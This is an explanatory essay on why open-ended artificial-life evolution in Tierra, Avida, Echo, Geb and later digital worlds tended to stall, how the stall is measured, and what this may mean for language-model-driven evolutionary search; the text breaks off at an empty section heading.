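# Why open-ended artificial evolution stalled, and what that means for automated search for AI capabilities

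## What open-ended evolution is and why its stalling matters

Open-ended evolution is an evolutionary process that keeps producing new adaptive forms and does not settle into a stable state. The idea belongs to artificial life, a research field that tries to recreate the processes of living things in software, hardware or chemistry. Since about 1990, researchers in the field have built computer worlds in which small programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time or space. Tierra and Avida are the best known of these worlds. The researchers hoped that a population of digital organisms would keep producing new adaptive forms, as living nature has.

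In most artificial worlds, evolution produced a burst of new forms and then reached a plateau. The programs kept changing, but no new kinds appeared and none grew more complex. In *Open-endedness*, a 2017 essay for general readers, Stanley, Lehman and Soros wrote that even the evolutionary algorithms aimed at creative variety "run out of steam pretty fast".

For decades this stalling puzzled only a small community. It matters more widely now because AI developers use the same kind of evolutionary process to search for better programs and AI agents, with a language model making the changes instead of random copying errors. The reasons earlier systems stalled may partly determine how far these searches can go.

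### The evolutionary loop

Every evolutionary system repeats the same cycle. It makes altered copies of what exists, tests them, keeps some, and starts again from those. A toy example is a hiker who has five things to pack and a bag that holds up to 10 kg.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5 | 9 |
| Stove | 3 | 5 |
| Sleeping bag | 2 | 6 |
| Book | 1 | 1 |
| Camera | 3 | 3 |

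A string of five ones and zeros, in the order of the table, can describe any way of packing the bag. For example, 01010 means "stove and book, nothing else". The string is the genotype, the inherited code of an individual. The packed bag is the phenotype, the body or behaviour that the code produces. Eiben and Smith's review *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* calls such strings the natural choice for problems of on/off decisions. It also describes the usual way to alter them, in which the computer decides at random, independently for each digit, whether to flip it. This procedure is a mutation operator, the general term for anything that produces a changed copy of a parent.

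The fitness function is the experimenter's rule for scoring individuals and deciding which ones reproduce. In the hiker example, it adds up the usefulness of the bag's contents and gives zero to any bag over 10 kg. The evaluator is the automatic test that applies the rule to each candidate. This takes a few additions for the hiker's bag but might take a long simulation for a walking robot.

Suppose the parent, 01010, scores 6, and its three altered copies are 00010, 01110 and 11010, which score 1, 12 and 15. Selection keeps 11010, a bag with the tent, stove and book, and the cycle repeats with that copy as the new parent.

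No single flip can now improve the bag, because removing any item lowers the score and adding either missing item breaks the weight limit. The best bag, 11100 with a score of 20, has the sleeping bag in place of the book, which takes two simultaneous flips. The operator may flip each position independently of the others, so a copy with exactly those two flips will eventually appear. No further improvement is possible after that, because this is the best of the 32 possible bags. Stanley and his co-authors say that evolutionary algorithms ordinarily end by converging on a solution or getting stuck on the way, and this example shows both.

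A search can benefit from keeping an archive, a collection of past solutions from which it draws new parents. Suppose the hiker's computer keeps the best bag it has found at each weight in kilograms. The 5 kg slot will eventually hold 01100 (stove and sleeping bag), which scores a mediocre 11 but is one flip away from the optimum. Such methods are called quality-diversity because they look for many different solutions, each as good as possible of its kind. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the standard version, MAP-Elites, in which the archive is a grid. The experimenter picks the features that define the grid, and each cell holds the highest-scoring solution with those features. The algorithm picks a parent at random from the cells, alters it, scores the result and files it in the matching cell.

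The newest systems keep this machinery but replace the random flips with changes written by a language model. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the individuals are computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the evaluator is ordinary code that runs each program and gives it a numerical score, and that some of the better-scoring programs go back to the language model as material for the next generation. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) defines this class of systems by the same parts: a task with an executable evaluator, a population or archive of programs, one or more language models that write the mutations, and a procedure for choosing which programs feed the next round.

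### Evolution with and without a target

The hiker's computer was solving a stated problem. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) calls this directed search, which optimises a single formal objective, as most machine learning does. Open-ended search is any search that people set up to keep producing new and worthwhile things without a fixed final goal.

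In an evolutionary algorithm, as Eiben and Smith point out, somebody defines fitness beforehand and it drives reproduction, whereas in nature an observer infers fitness afterwards from which organisms survived and left offspring. The classic digital worlds imitate nature in this respect. A program in Tierra gets no score. It either copies itself or fails to, and its copies either fill the memory or die out.

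Being evolutionary and being open-ended are separate properties. AlphaEvolve is evolutionary, but its search on any given problem is directed, because an evaluator's score determines which programs count as better. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) discuss AdA, a reinforcement learning agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Training favours the tasks from which the agent has most to learn, and the agent acquires an ever wider range of skills. They consider AdA open-ended only for a while, because the novelty levels off after about a month of training, which shows that plateaus also occur outside evolutionary systems. They attribute this one to the limited richness of the tasks and the limited size of the network.

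The usual starting point for defining open-ended evolution is *Open-Ended Evolution*, the report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop at York. The report loosely describes an open-ended evolutionary system as one that can produce "a continual stream of novel organisms" and does not settle into a quasi-stable state after which nothing fundamentally new occurs. Some researchers also require that the most complex organisms, or the ecosystem as a whole, grow more complex over time. Alastair Channon, who built one of the digital worlds, argued at York against including complexity in the definition, because then nobody could ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity to grow.

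The word "fundamentally" is essential to that definition because it excludes trivial novelty. Channon gives the example of a world of digit strings in which longer strings have the advantage. The strings will lengthen for as long as the computer runs, and each extra digit is technically a new adaptive trait, but nobody would call the result inventive. Researchers have proposed formal definitions and statistical tests to exclude such cases but still haven't agreed on one. The loose definition is enough for most purposes.

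### Signs and causes

The York participants also separated the observable signs of open-endedness, which they called hallmarks, from the mechanisms that might explain them. One hallmark is ongoing adaptive novelty, which includes new adaptations, new kinds of organism, improvements in the capacity to evolve, and major transitions. In a major transition, creatures that used to reproduce independently become parts of a larger creature that reproduces as a whole, as single cells once did in the ancestors of animals. Another hallmark is ongoing growth in complexity, either of the organisms or of their interactions, as when food webs become more intricate. These changes must keep occurring for evolution to be open-ended, so a single major transition in a computer would be remarkable but not enough.

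Proposed mechanisms for open-ended evolution include a large enough population, a long enough run, a large enough space of possible forms, and natural selection itself. Showing that one of these made evolution open-ended takes an experiment, or at least an argument, because it can't be observed directly in a run.

Novelty search, an algorithm that chooses parents for being unlike anything that has turned up before, shows why we need to distinguish the hallmarks of open-ended evolution from their causes. It generates new adaptations one after another, which is one of the hallmarks. But as Taylor and his co-authors point out, it does so by design, because it selects directly for new behaviour, and it can succeed only where the system already contains whatever makes new adaptations possible. We therefore learn little about the cause from seeing the hallmark. Likewise, if a world stops showing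 the hallmarks, we cannot tell from that alone which mechanism was missing, or whether any was.

A few items belong on both lists. A major transition, for example, is a sign of open-ended evolution and may also cause much more of it, because each new kind of creature makes new ways of living possible.

### Why the living world counts as proof

Biological evolution does seem to have kept going. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate of about a trillion species of microbe alone, and gives the reasoning behind this common view: evolution has been creative for some 4 billion years, and as far as anyone knows its physical, chemical and biological mechanisms have not changed. A statistical test that Bedau, Packard and others applied to families of organisms in the fossil record also classified the biosphere as open-ended. The digital worlds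 look poor next to the history of life, which Stanley and his co-authors describe as "a single run of a single algorithm" that invented all of nature.

At York, Guillaume Beslon conjectured that biology cannot be open-ended with respect to major transitions, because each higher level of organisation has fewer individuals, and a beneficial mutation is less likely to spread through an entire population when that population is small. This would limit only one hallmark of open-ended evolution. Copying, variation and selection have still kept producing new forms for an extremely long time.

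Stanley and his co-authors think there is no obvious reason why open-ended evolution should be possible only in nature and not in a computer, just as birds are not the only things that can fly. This is reasonable but unproven. The biosphere shows that open-ended evolution can happen under Earth's conditions, but not which of those conditions mattered.

People in AI care about that run because it produced human intelligence. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman describe evolution as, in effect, an undirected research programme into intelligent computation, one branch of which led to humans, even though the only pressure on organisms was to survive and reproduce. Most researchers try to assemble AI by hand from separate inventions. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Clune says that work should continue, but proposes that the field shift a substantial share of its effort to algorithms that generate AI automatically.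 He calls Darwinian evolution an "existence proof" that such algorithms can work, though he concedes that it used "unfathomable amounts of computation".

The proof is weaker than it looks, because every civilisation that looks back at its own past will find that evolution produced it, however rarely that happens. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) compare a world where intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one living planet in $10^{1000}$. Our own existence shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but without further assumptions we cannot infer from it which of these worlds we live in, or whether the process is easy enough to repeat. Shulman and Bostrom then examine evidence that survives this objection, such as the timing of evolutionary steps and traits that evolved more than once. They conclude that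 the evolutionary record should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible, but leave open the possibility that intelligence is exceedingly hard to evolve.

Hughes and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, go further. They argue that no AI could be superhuman across a wide range of tasks without open-endedness, because it would have to make discoveries that are not already in its training data. If they are right, the stall of artificial evolution is either holding back AI progress or a warning that progress could speed up abruptly when the stall ends, depending on what caused it.

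### Five explanations and three disputes

Researchers have offered five main explanations of the stall. They do not exclude one another.

- The yardstick may be at fault, since most definitions, as *TerraLingua* (2026) notes, require researchers to fix in advance what they will measure, and an open-ended system would produce novelty of kinds that nobody had listed.
- The worlds may have lacked a necessary condition, such as a minimum test that organisms must pass before they reproduce, together with a steady supply of new ways to pass it.
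- The runs may simply have been too small and too short, which some participants at York thought the sensible thing to assume until someone shows otherwise.
- Fixed objectives may block discovery, because a search that keeps only what improves its score throws away the odd intermediate forms from which later inventions could have grown.
- Blind mutation may have been the weak part, in which case language models, which Hughes and colleagues describe as "general mutation operators", could supply the informed changes that random edits almost never hit upon.

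The stalling matters to three disputes about present-day AI. The first is whether searches that use language models still stall. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a large study of methods for evolving AI agents, identifies a bottleneck in selection, because when scores are noisy, picking the better of two candidates can be no better than chance. The second is whether evolutionary search is a plausible route to dangerous capabilities, meaning AI abilities that could cause severe harm, such as advanced cyberattack, help with biological weapons or unsupervised AI research. The third is whether open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary training. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is, because a safety check on what a system has produced so far may reveal little about the stranger things it produces later.

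## What happened in Tierra, Avida and later digital worlds

### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) compared its processor time to the energy that living things use, and its memory to the space they live in. Ray, an ecologist, hoped to set off a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than half a billion years ago.

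Tierra's memory, the "soup", holds 60,000 instructions. Each creature is a program that occupies a stretch of it. No other creature can write there, but any creature can read or run its code. A routine called the slicer repeatedly gives each creature a short turn on the processor. When the soup is 80% full, another routine, the reaper, starts killing creatures. It generally kills the oldest first, but a creature that keeps making errors moves up the queue and dies sooner. Random bit flips hit the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying adds about one more flip for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

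In ordinary machine code almost any random change breaks the program, so Tierra uses a language that tolerates such changes better. It has only 32 instructions, and programs locate code in memory by searching for patterns instead of using numbered addresses. For example, a jump followed by the pattern 0001 goes to the nearest 1110. The nearest match may lie inside another creature, which led to most of Tierra's surprises.

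Ray wrote one creature by hand, the 80-instruction "ancestor", which does nothing but reproduce. It finds the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, reserves that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and divides. A single ancestor filled the soup with about 375 creatures after some 400,000 instructions.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took the larger machines of the time a few minutes. A single mutation could produce one by changing the label of the ancestor's copy routine from 1100 to 1110, the label for the creature's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, which left out the copy routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but their search for a copy routine continued into neighbouring memory, and if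 a complete creature lay close enough, they ran its routine to copy themselves. Parasites had less code to copy, so they multiplied until hosts became scarce, then died back until the hosts recovered.

An arms race followed. Some 79-instruction hosts resisted the parasite, which soon died out among them but could live alongside the ancestor indefinitely. A 51-instruction parasite then evolved a way around the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copy routine, the routine never returned control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into making hyper-parasites, and this drove the parasites extinct. The survivors were close relatives, and some evolved into 61-instruction creatures that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Finally, 27-instruction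 cheaters settled between these cooperators and seized control as it passed from one to the next.

Nobody had programmed these relationships. According to *an intricate adaptation*, another of his texts on Tierra, the whole arms race took about a billion instructions, or well under a day on the larger machines.

### Shrinking and turnover

In longer runs, Tierra's results depended on how the slicer divided processor time. If every creature got the same amount, small ones had the advantage, and evolution mostly made creatures smaller. Ray's *Evolutionary Optimization* reports that the smallest complete replicator had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor cycles to copy itself, against 839 for the ancestor. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions and could not get smaller however long they continued. A shorter replicator was possible, but those runs could not easily reach it through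 small changes.

If processor time rose in proportion to length, neither small nor large creatures had a built-in advantage. The longest runs in the 1991 paper, up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, used this size-neutral setting. Creatures with lengths in the 80s dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another one or two million, creatures roughly 400 to 800 instructions long took over. After that, long quiet periods alternated with short chaotic ones, but the typical size stayed in or near that range. Two of these communities died out, probably because genomes had become so long that hardly any copy was intact.

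A simple count of new forms would not have shown the stall. In a run of 526 million instructions, creatures of 93 different lengths reached a population of at least five. In another run of 2.56 billion instructions, creatures of 367 lengths did. New lengths appeared at nearly the same rate in the longer run, but they weren't new ways of life.

Maley's *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* offers an explanation for why diversity stalled in Tierra. In the living world, an innovation occasionally opens up a new way of life and leaves the old ones in place, so the number of ways to live increases. In Tierra, only the first parasites did this. Later innovations mostly drove earlier forms extinct and tapped no unused resource, so forms replaced one another without really increasing diversity. Maley also notes that most of the sunlight reaching Earth goes unused, whereas digital worlds typically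 fill up, as Tierra's soup did almost before evolution began, and use all the energy they have.

One of Ray's experiments supports Maley's exception for parasites. Ray put hosts of 20 sizes together with mutation switched off, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he repeated the run with one parasite added, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's own. Hyper-parasites reduced diversity by wiping out the parasites, which left a community of near-identical relatives.

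Taylor reaches a similar verdict in *Creativity in Evolution* by examining the innovations themselves. Some made code more efficient, and others gave creatures new ways to exploit or resist other creatures. The limited ways Tierran creatures can interact restricted both kinds, which he calls "more-of-the-same". He thinks creatures would have to evolve ways of sensing and affecting parts of their world that they had never dealt with before to produce something fundamentally new.

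One run offers some evidence on the other side. After 15 billion instructions, it contained a creature only 36 instructions long, with a cleverer copy routine than the ancestor's. The ancestor checks whether it has finished after copying each instruction. The evolved creature copies three instructions between checks, a trick programmers call unrolling the loop, so it spends six processor cycles per instruction instead of ten. *Increasing Complexity*, also from Ray's writings on Tierra, presents this as evolution gradually building a more complex algorithm in less than half the space. The design is impressive, but it is still a faster way to copy, which is the kind of progress Taylor had in mind.

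### Separating length from complexity

Tierran creatures that grew longer did not necessarily become more complex, because a genome can grow by collecting junk. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish (2003) tried to measure how much of the code mattered.

His idea was to count how many other programs would behave in exactly the same way. If nearly any change to a program alters its behaviour, few others match it, and its code carries a lot of information. If large parts can change without effect, a huge number of programs match it, and the code carries little. Simplified to programs of a single length $\ell$, the complexity in instructions is

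$$C = \ell - \log_{32} \Omega$$

where $\Omega$ is the number of programs of that length with the same behaviour, and 32 is the number of instructions in the language. Take a creature of 80 instructions, 20 of which could be anything at all. Then $\Omega = 32^{20}$, and the complexity is $80 - 20 = 60$. Adding 300 instructions of pure junk raises $\ell$ by 300 and multiplies $\Omega$ by $32^{300}$, so the complexity stays at 60.

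It is hard to decide when two Tierran creatures behave the same, because a creature's behaviour includes what it does to others. Standish took the creatures from a long run, ran them against one another in pairs in a fast simulator, and grouped together those that interacted identically with all the rest. This left 26 types. Each had $32^{20}$ variants, too many to check, so he followed the harmless mutations outward for two steps and sampled at random where they were too dense to count. The calculation took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many processors.

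The run was size-neutral and lasted 6 billion instructions. Creatures grew from 80 to as many as 526 instructions within the first 1.4 billion, but their complexity did not increase. Some of the types he measured show the pattern:

| First appeared (millions of instructions) | Length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the ancestor) | 80 | 70.0 |
| 2 (the first parasite) | 45 | 36.8 |
| 359 | 236 | 63.8 |
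| 2,434 | 198 | 39.4 |
| 3,321 | 397 | 34.3 |
| 5,104 | 38 | 26.2 |

The creature with 397 instructions was five times as long as the ancestor but about half as complex. Every type that first appeared after the 2-billion mark scored below 44, so complexity seems to have fallen.

This result comes from one run, which Standish says was not especially long. He allows that useful complexity might take much longer to build up in the junk. The result also depends on his definition of behaviour. His measure caps a creature's complexity at its length, so the 36-instruction creature with the unrolled loop could score at most 36, about half the ancestor's score, however sophisticated its copy routine.

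Ray's team later ran Tierra across the internet to give it a richer environment. According to Standish, the team got creatures made of several cooperating cells to persist despite mutation, but did not achieve the growth in complexity it wanted.

### Avida and the EQU experiment

Avida is a digital world inspired by Tierra, but its creatures can also earn extra processor time by doing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study the old problem of how random mutation and selection can build something that needs many parts working together.

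The feature they chose was a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". A creature performs it by reading two strings of 32 binary digits and outputting a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. With four-digit strings, 1100 and 1010 would give 1001. The Avida language has 26 instructions, and the only one that does logic is NAND, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. A creature needs at least five NAND operations to perform EQU, more than for any other function of one or two inputs. The shortest program the team could write for EQU had 19 instructions, and that program couldn't reproduce.

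Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. Fifteen instructions handled reproduction and the other 35 did nothing. The creatures lived on a grid, and every newborn replaced a neighbour or its own parent. Copying errors changed, added or deleted instructions. A run lasted about 16,000 generations, based on the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

In the main version of the experiment, nine functions earned a creature more processor time. The simplest doubled it, harder ones multiplied it by 4, 8 or 16, and EQU multiplied it by 32. These multipliers were multiplied together, so a creature that performed all nine functions would run about 33 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

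EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that had all nine rewards. In another 50 populations, only EQU was rewarded, and it never evolved, even though these populations produced more genotypes on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of them, and at least once under each set of rewards. It needed some simpler functions to build on, but no particular one was essential.

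The researchers could follow every mutation that led to EQU. In the population they studied most closely, it first appeared 111 mutational steps after the ancestor, in a creature of 60 instructions. Knocking out any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the function, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before EQU had knocked out a simpler function and cut the creature's fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation.

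This experiment is strong evidence that blind mutation and selection can assemble a complex feature. One could object that the researchers biased the result by choosing a feature with useful simpler stages. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such stages, and the results from the 50 populations without them support this.

But it is not open-ended evolution, because the researchers wrote the list of rewards. A creature that happened to perform a calculation outside the list would gain nothing from it, and its descendants would soon lose the ability. The list was also short. In the closely studied population, the line of descent leading to the final dominant creature performed all nine functions by step 306 of 344. After that it could still evolve to copy itself more efficiently, but no further calculation would be rewarded. Researchers can extend the list, and Standish notes that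 Avida's creatures grew more complex when given a series of arithmetical tasks. But the researchers then have to supply the new challenges, which in nature come from the living world itself.

### Self-replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with a replicator that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) starts with random bytes instead. Its main world contains 131,072 strings of 64 bytes. In each round, or epoch, the computer joins strings in random pairs, runs each pair as one program, and separates the halves. The language, BFF, has ten commands, which can move along the joined string, change its bytes and copy them. There is no score and no built-in reproduction.

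In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicating code took over within 16,000 epochs. The team detected this partly by compressing the whole population, since copies compress far better than random bytes. Similar takeovers happened in other simple programming languages. In one called SUBLEQ, whose shortest known replicator is 60 bytes long, no replicator arose from random code, though those the researchers planted often spread.

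The team thought that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote one another, since takeovers were about as common with random mutation switched off. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group at Google, then introduced a test that recognises a single replicator before it spreads. The original system went through about 5 million programs, on average, before a replicator appeared. Drawing completely random strings took 29 million, but drawing strings in which about half the bytes were commands took only 450,000. Interaction between programs therefore does not especially help in finding a replicator, though a replicator does need other programs to overwrite before it can take over.

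These experiments are more relevant to how evolution starts than to whether it keeps going. Replicators continued to change after the takeover. In one BFF run, a new family displaced the first, and in a two-dimensional world several slightly different replicators were still competing after 20,000 steps. In another version, with all the code on one long tape, replicators changed over time but stayed broadly similar. Nobody has yet shown a long series of new kinds of replicator.

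*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) combined random starting programs with tasks like Avida's. More than half a million random 32-byte programs were spread over 32 regions, each with a different polynomial to calculate. A correct answer made a program more likely to meet others, but the program still had to copy itself using its own code. Over a million epochs, programs evolved that could both copy themselves and calculate the polynomials. The first replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying code, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Compact replicators, which left room for calculation, then replaced them. When the researchers removed the instruction that the compact design relied on, another compact design evolved.

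Populations that worked alone on a single hard polynomial consistently failed, even with rewards for partial progress. Hard solutions emerged reliably only when programs from different regions occasionally met, which let a solution to an easy task become the starting point for a harder one. This agrees with the EQU result. The system also has the same limit, because people chose the 32 tasks, even though the means of reproduction evolved.

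### Worlds that might keep going

Researchers have built many worlds since Tierra, including Echo, Geb and Chromaria. In some recent ones, language models write the organisms. Another line of work uses grids of cells instead of programs. It descends from the Game of Life, in which cells switch on and off according to their neighbours. Lenia (2018) lets each cell take any value between 0 and 1 and produces smooth, lifelike moving patterns.

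Flow-Lenia, a 2023 extension, treats these values as amounts of matter and keeps the total constant. At each step, the computer calculates how attractive each cell is from the matter around it. Matter flows towards attractive cells and spreads out where it gets too dense. Each parcel of matter carries its own settings for what attracts it, and these act as its genotype. When parcels with different settings meet in one cell, a rule determines which settings survive there, and occasional random changes to the settings serve as mutations. Because no new matter appears, one genotype can gain matter only if others lose it.

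*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for settings that produce varied behaviour. The search picks a combination of measurements to aim for, takes an earlier simulation that came close, alters its settings and runs it again. It found worlds with patterns that seemed to feed on one another, form colonies, or diverge on either side of a barrier as separated species do. When the researchers reran a selection at six grid sizes and seven durations, some of the larger worlds contained coherent structures bigger than an entire small world. But most of this variety is between worlds, and the search was selecting for it, so it does not show that any single world kept producing new kinds of behaviour.

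*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) goes further and claims "unbounded" growth in complexity. In the latest version of the system, patterns of connected cells compete on a grid. A hash function, which turns any input into an arbitrary but repeatable number, gives each pattern a score, and the higher scorer copies itself over the loser with some errors. Cells come in 1,000 types, so each extra cell multiplies the number of possible patterns by at least 1,000. For any pattern, a larger one with a higher score very probably exists.

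The patterns did grow, but the experiments on how competition affects growth used 30 runs per setting, each only 2,000 steps long, which is far too short to show that growth has no limit. "Complexity" here means the number of cells in a pattern. Unlike Tierra's junk, every cell affects the score, but the score is arbitrary, so a larger pattern counts as more complex without having a new ability. This resembles Channon's world of ever-longer digit strings. In the original setting, a single type of pattern usually took over the grid. Variety improved when patterns competed only with nearby ones and the computer sometimes scored two competitors jointly.

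In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) reports experiments totaling more than a million generations in a world with no fitness function. Evolutionary activity continued in 7 of 12 runs, but complexity reached a plateau. Letting organisms modify their environment did not end the plateau. When the system also protected newly formed species, there were early signs of new structure, though the evidence is preliminary.

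## The view that the stall depends on how it is measured

Whether the Genesis runs stalled depends on which measure one trusts. Their complexity levelled off, but their evolutionary activity often continued. The same doubt applies to most reports of a plateau, because researchers have to decide beforehand what to count, such as genes or whole genotypes. According to Taylor and colleagues, Wolfgang Banzhaf argued at York that novelty has meaning only relative to some model of the system. A flipped digit in a genotype is new within the model, but a count of genotypes could miss novelties that change the model itself.

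The evidence for digital worlds and for the history of life comes from different kinds of data, and life on Earth may not have reached its limits yet. These are also reasons to doubt the comparison that makes digital worlds look stalled.

### Counting what lasts

The best-known yardstick is a set of statistics that Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, used to compare a digital world with the fossil record. They assume that useful things tend to last. The researcher chooses a type of component, for example the genotype, and gives each one a counter. The counter $a_i(t)$, the activity of component $i$ at time $t$, rises by one in every time step in which the component exists. If the component goes extinct, it no longer counts. Activity in this version is therefore just age, and four statistics follow from it:

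- Diversity, $D(t)$, is the number of components present.
- Total activity, $A_{cum}(t) = \sum_i a_i(t)$, is the sum of their ages.
- Mean activity, $\bar{A}_{cum}(t) = A_{cum}(t)/D(t)$, is their average age.
- New activity, $A_{new}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$, includes only components in a narrow band of ages. They are old enough that luck is an unlikely explanation for their survival, but young enough to be recent.

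For example, three genotypes aged 5, 3 and 1 have a diversity of 3, a total activity of 9 and a mean activity of 3. If the band runs from 3 to 4, only the middle genotype falls inside it, so new activity is 3/3 = 1. If the oldest genotype dies out in the next time step and a new one appears, the ages become 4, 2 and 1. Total activity drops to 7 despite the new genotype, because that genotype starts at age 1. Total activity can keep growing only if the population keeps many of its existing genotypes. But it would also grow in a population that never changed, so the test requires new activity as well.

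Useless genotypes sometimes last by luck too. To correct for this, Bedau and his co-authors use a neutral shadow, a second population with the same mutation rates. Whenever a creature reproduces or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen creature does the same in the shadow. Genotypes in the shadow can last only by luck, so the researchers subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's. They also use the shadow to set the band for new activity. Young genotypes are relatively more common in the shadow and old ones in the real run, and the band sits around the age at which genotypes are equally common in both.

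### Echo and the fossil record

Bedau and his co-authors tested Echo, a digital world that John Holland designed to show natural selection creating complex structures. They picked it because they thought it an especially promising candidate for complex evolution. An Echo agent carries a string of letters and must collect enough of the same letters from its surroundings to copy the string. Agents fight, trade or swap genetic material depending on whether certain parts of their strings match. Nobody scores them, so an agent's success depends on which other agents are around.

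They sorted what they saw into three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all neutral shadows; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2. Bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | the fossil record |

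Bedau and colleagues varied Echo's mutation rate, interaction rate and cost of living, but it never reached class 3. For the fossil record, they used one database of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and another of 3,358 families of marine animals. The data start at the Cambrian explosion, about 540 million years ago. Diversity grew over that time despite the mass extinctions, and new families kept appearing. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system existing at the time belonged in class 3.

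The difference is striking, but the two sides don't match well. The components were genotypes in Echo and whole families in the fossil record. The fossils had no shadow, because the researchers took a family's presence in the record as good evidence that it was well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent periods have left more fossils to study, which can make diversity appear to grow.

Geology may account for some of the growth that did occur. Standish, in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* (2000), points out that the supercontinent Pangaea broke up during this time. Diversity on a landmass is roughly proportional to its area to the power 0.3. If one continent splits into six equal parts and almost nothing migrates between them, each part supports $(1/6)^{0.3} \approx 0.58$ times the original diversity, and the six together support $6 \times 0.58 \approx 3.5$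 times as much. By this calculation, which Standish presents as very rough, the breakup would account for a significant fraction of the increase since the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago.

The formal definition of "unbounded" is also a problem. It requires a statistic's highest value so far to keep growing forever, at least in proportion to time. No finite run can establish that, and a statistic that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded even though it had no ceiling. Maley thinks the fair comparison is between nature and a digital world that is still filling up, because digital worlds fill up early and Earth still has energy to spare. On this view, a biosphere observed for long enough might look stalled too.

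### Geb passes the test

In Channon, in *Passing the ALife test* (2001), a digital world reached class 3 for the first time.

The world, Geb, is a grid of 20 by 20 squares that holds at most 400 agents. Each agent has a small neural network, which grows during its life according to rules encoded in its genotype, a string of ones and zeros. The network's outputs control five actions: reproducing with the agent in front, killing it, turning left, turning right and moving forward. Its inputs come from the networks of nearby agents. Geb has no fitness function, and whether an agent survives depends entirely on what the agents do to one another.

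Channon defined components as the growth rules that agents actually use, excluding the parts of each rule that can often change without effect. Limits on agents and neurons guaranteed that diversity would stay bounded, but Geb passed the test through rising mean activity, a route that Bedau and his co-authors had recognised as possible but had never observed. Over 6 million time steps and more than 580 million reproductions, mean activity kept climbing and new activity stayed positive, both well above the shadow. Of 20 runs, 17 showed this pattern.

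Channon then found two faults in the test. The shadow starts out like the real population but drifts away from it, so it stops representing what chance would do to that population. Mean activity is also easy to inflate, because a single component that never dies keeps raising the average indefinitely. When he used the median instead, it appeared to level off after he subtracted the shadow, but he did not trust that result either because of the drift.

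Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) presents a stricter version of the test. Every 1,000 time steps, the computer resets the shadow to match the real population. A component gains a point if it survives the interval in the real run but not in the shadow, and loses a point if the reverse is true. The median must now grow without bound, as well as the total. Geb passed again, in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population either nearly died out or stopped reproducing.

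The agents' behaviour was less impressive. Members of the first dominant species turned in circles while trying to kill and mate, and they kept one another moving with their signals. Then "rebels" evolved that turned to face these agents and attacked them. The networks of later species were too hard to understand, so Channon could say only that these species resembled earlier ones but were different. Geb's pass is good evidence that selection kept preserving new rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules produced inventions that nobody could recognise or endless small variations on turning and fighting. In his later experiments with larger worlds, complexity grew only logarithmically with world size, which fits the second possibility better.

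Even the median can mislead. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues note in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019) that it will rise forever if selection preserves just over half the components by removing altered versions. In a population with eleven genes, six of which are indispensable and never change, the median is the sixth-highest activity, so it belongs to one of those six and rises steadily, provided the shadow keeps losing them. The other five genes could be replaced repeatedly without accumulating anything, and their turnover would supply the new activity.

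### Attempts to fool the test

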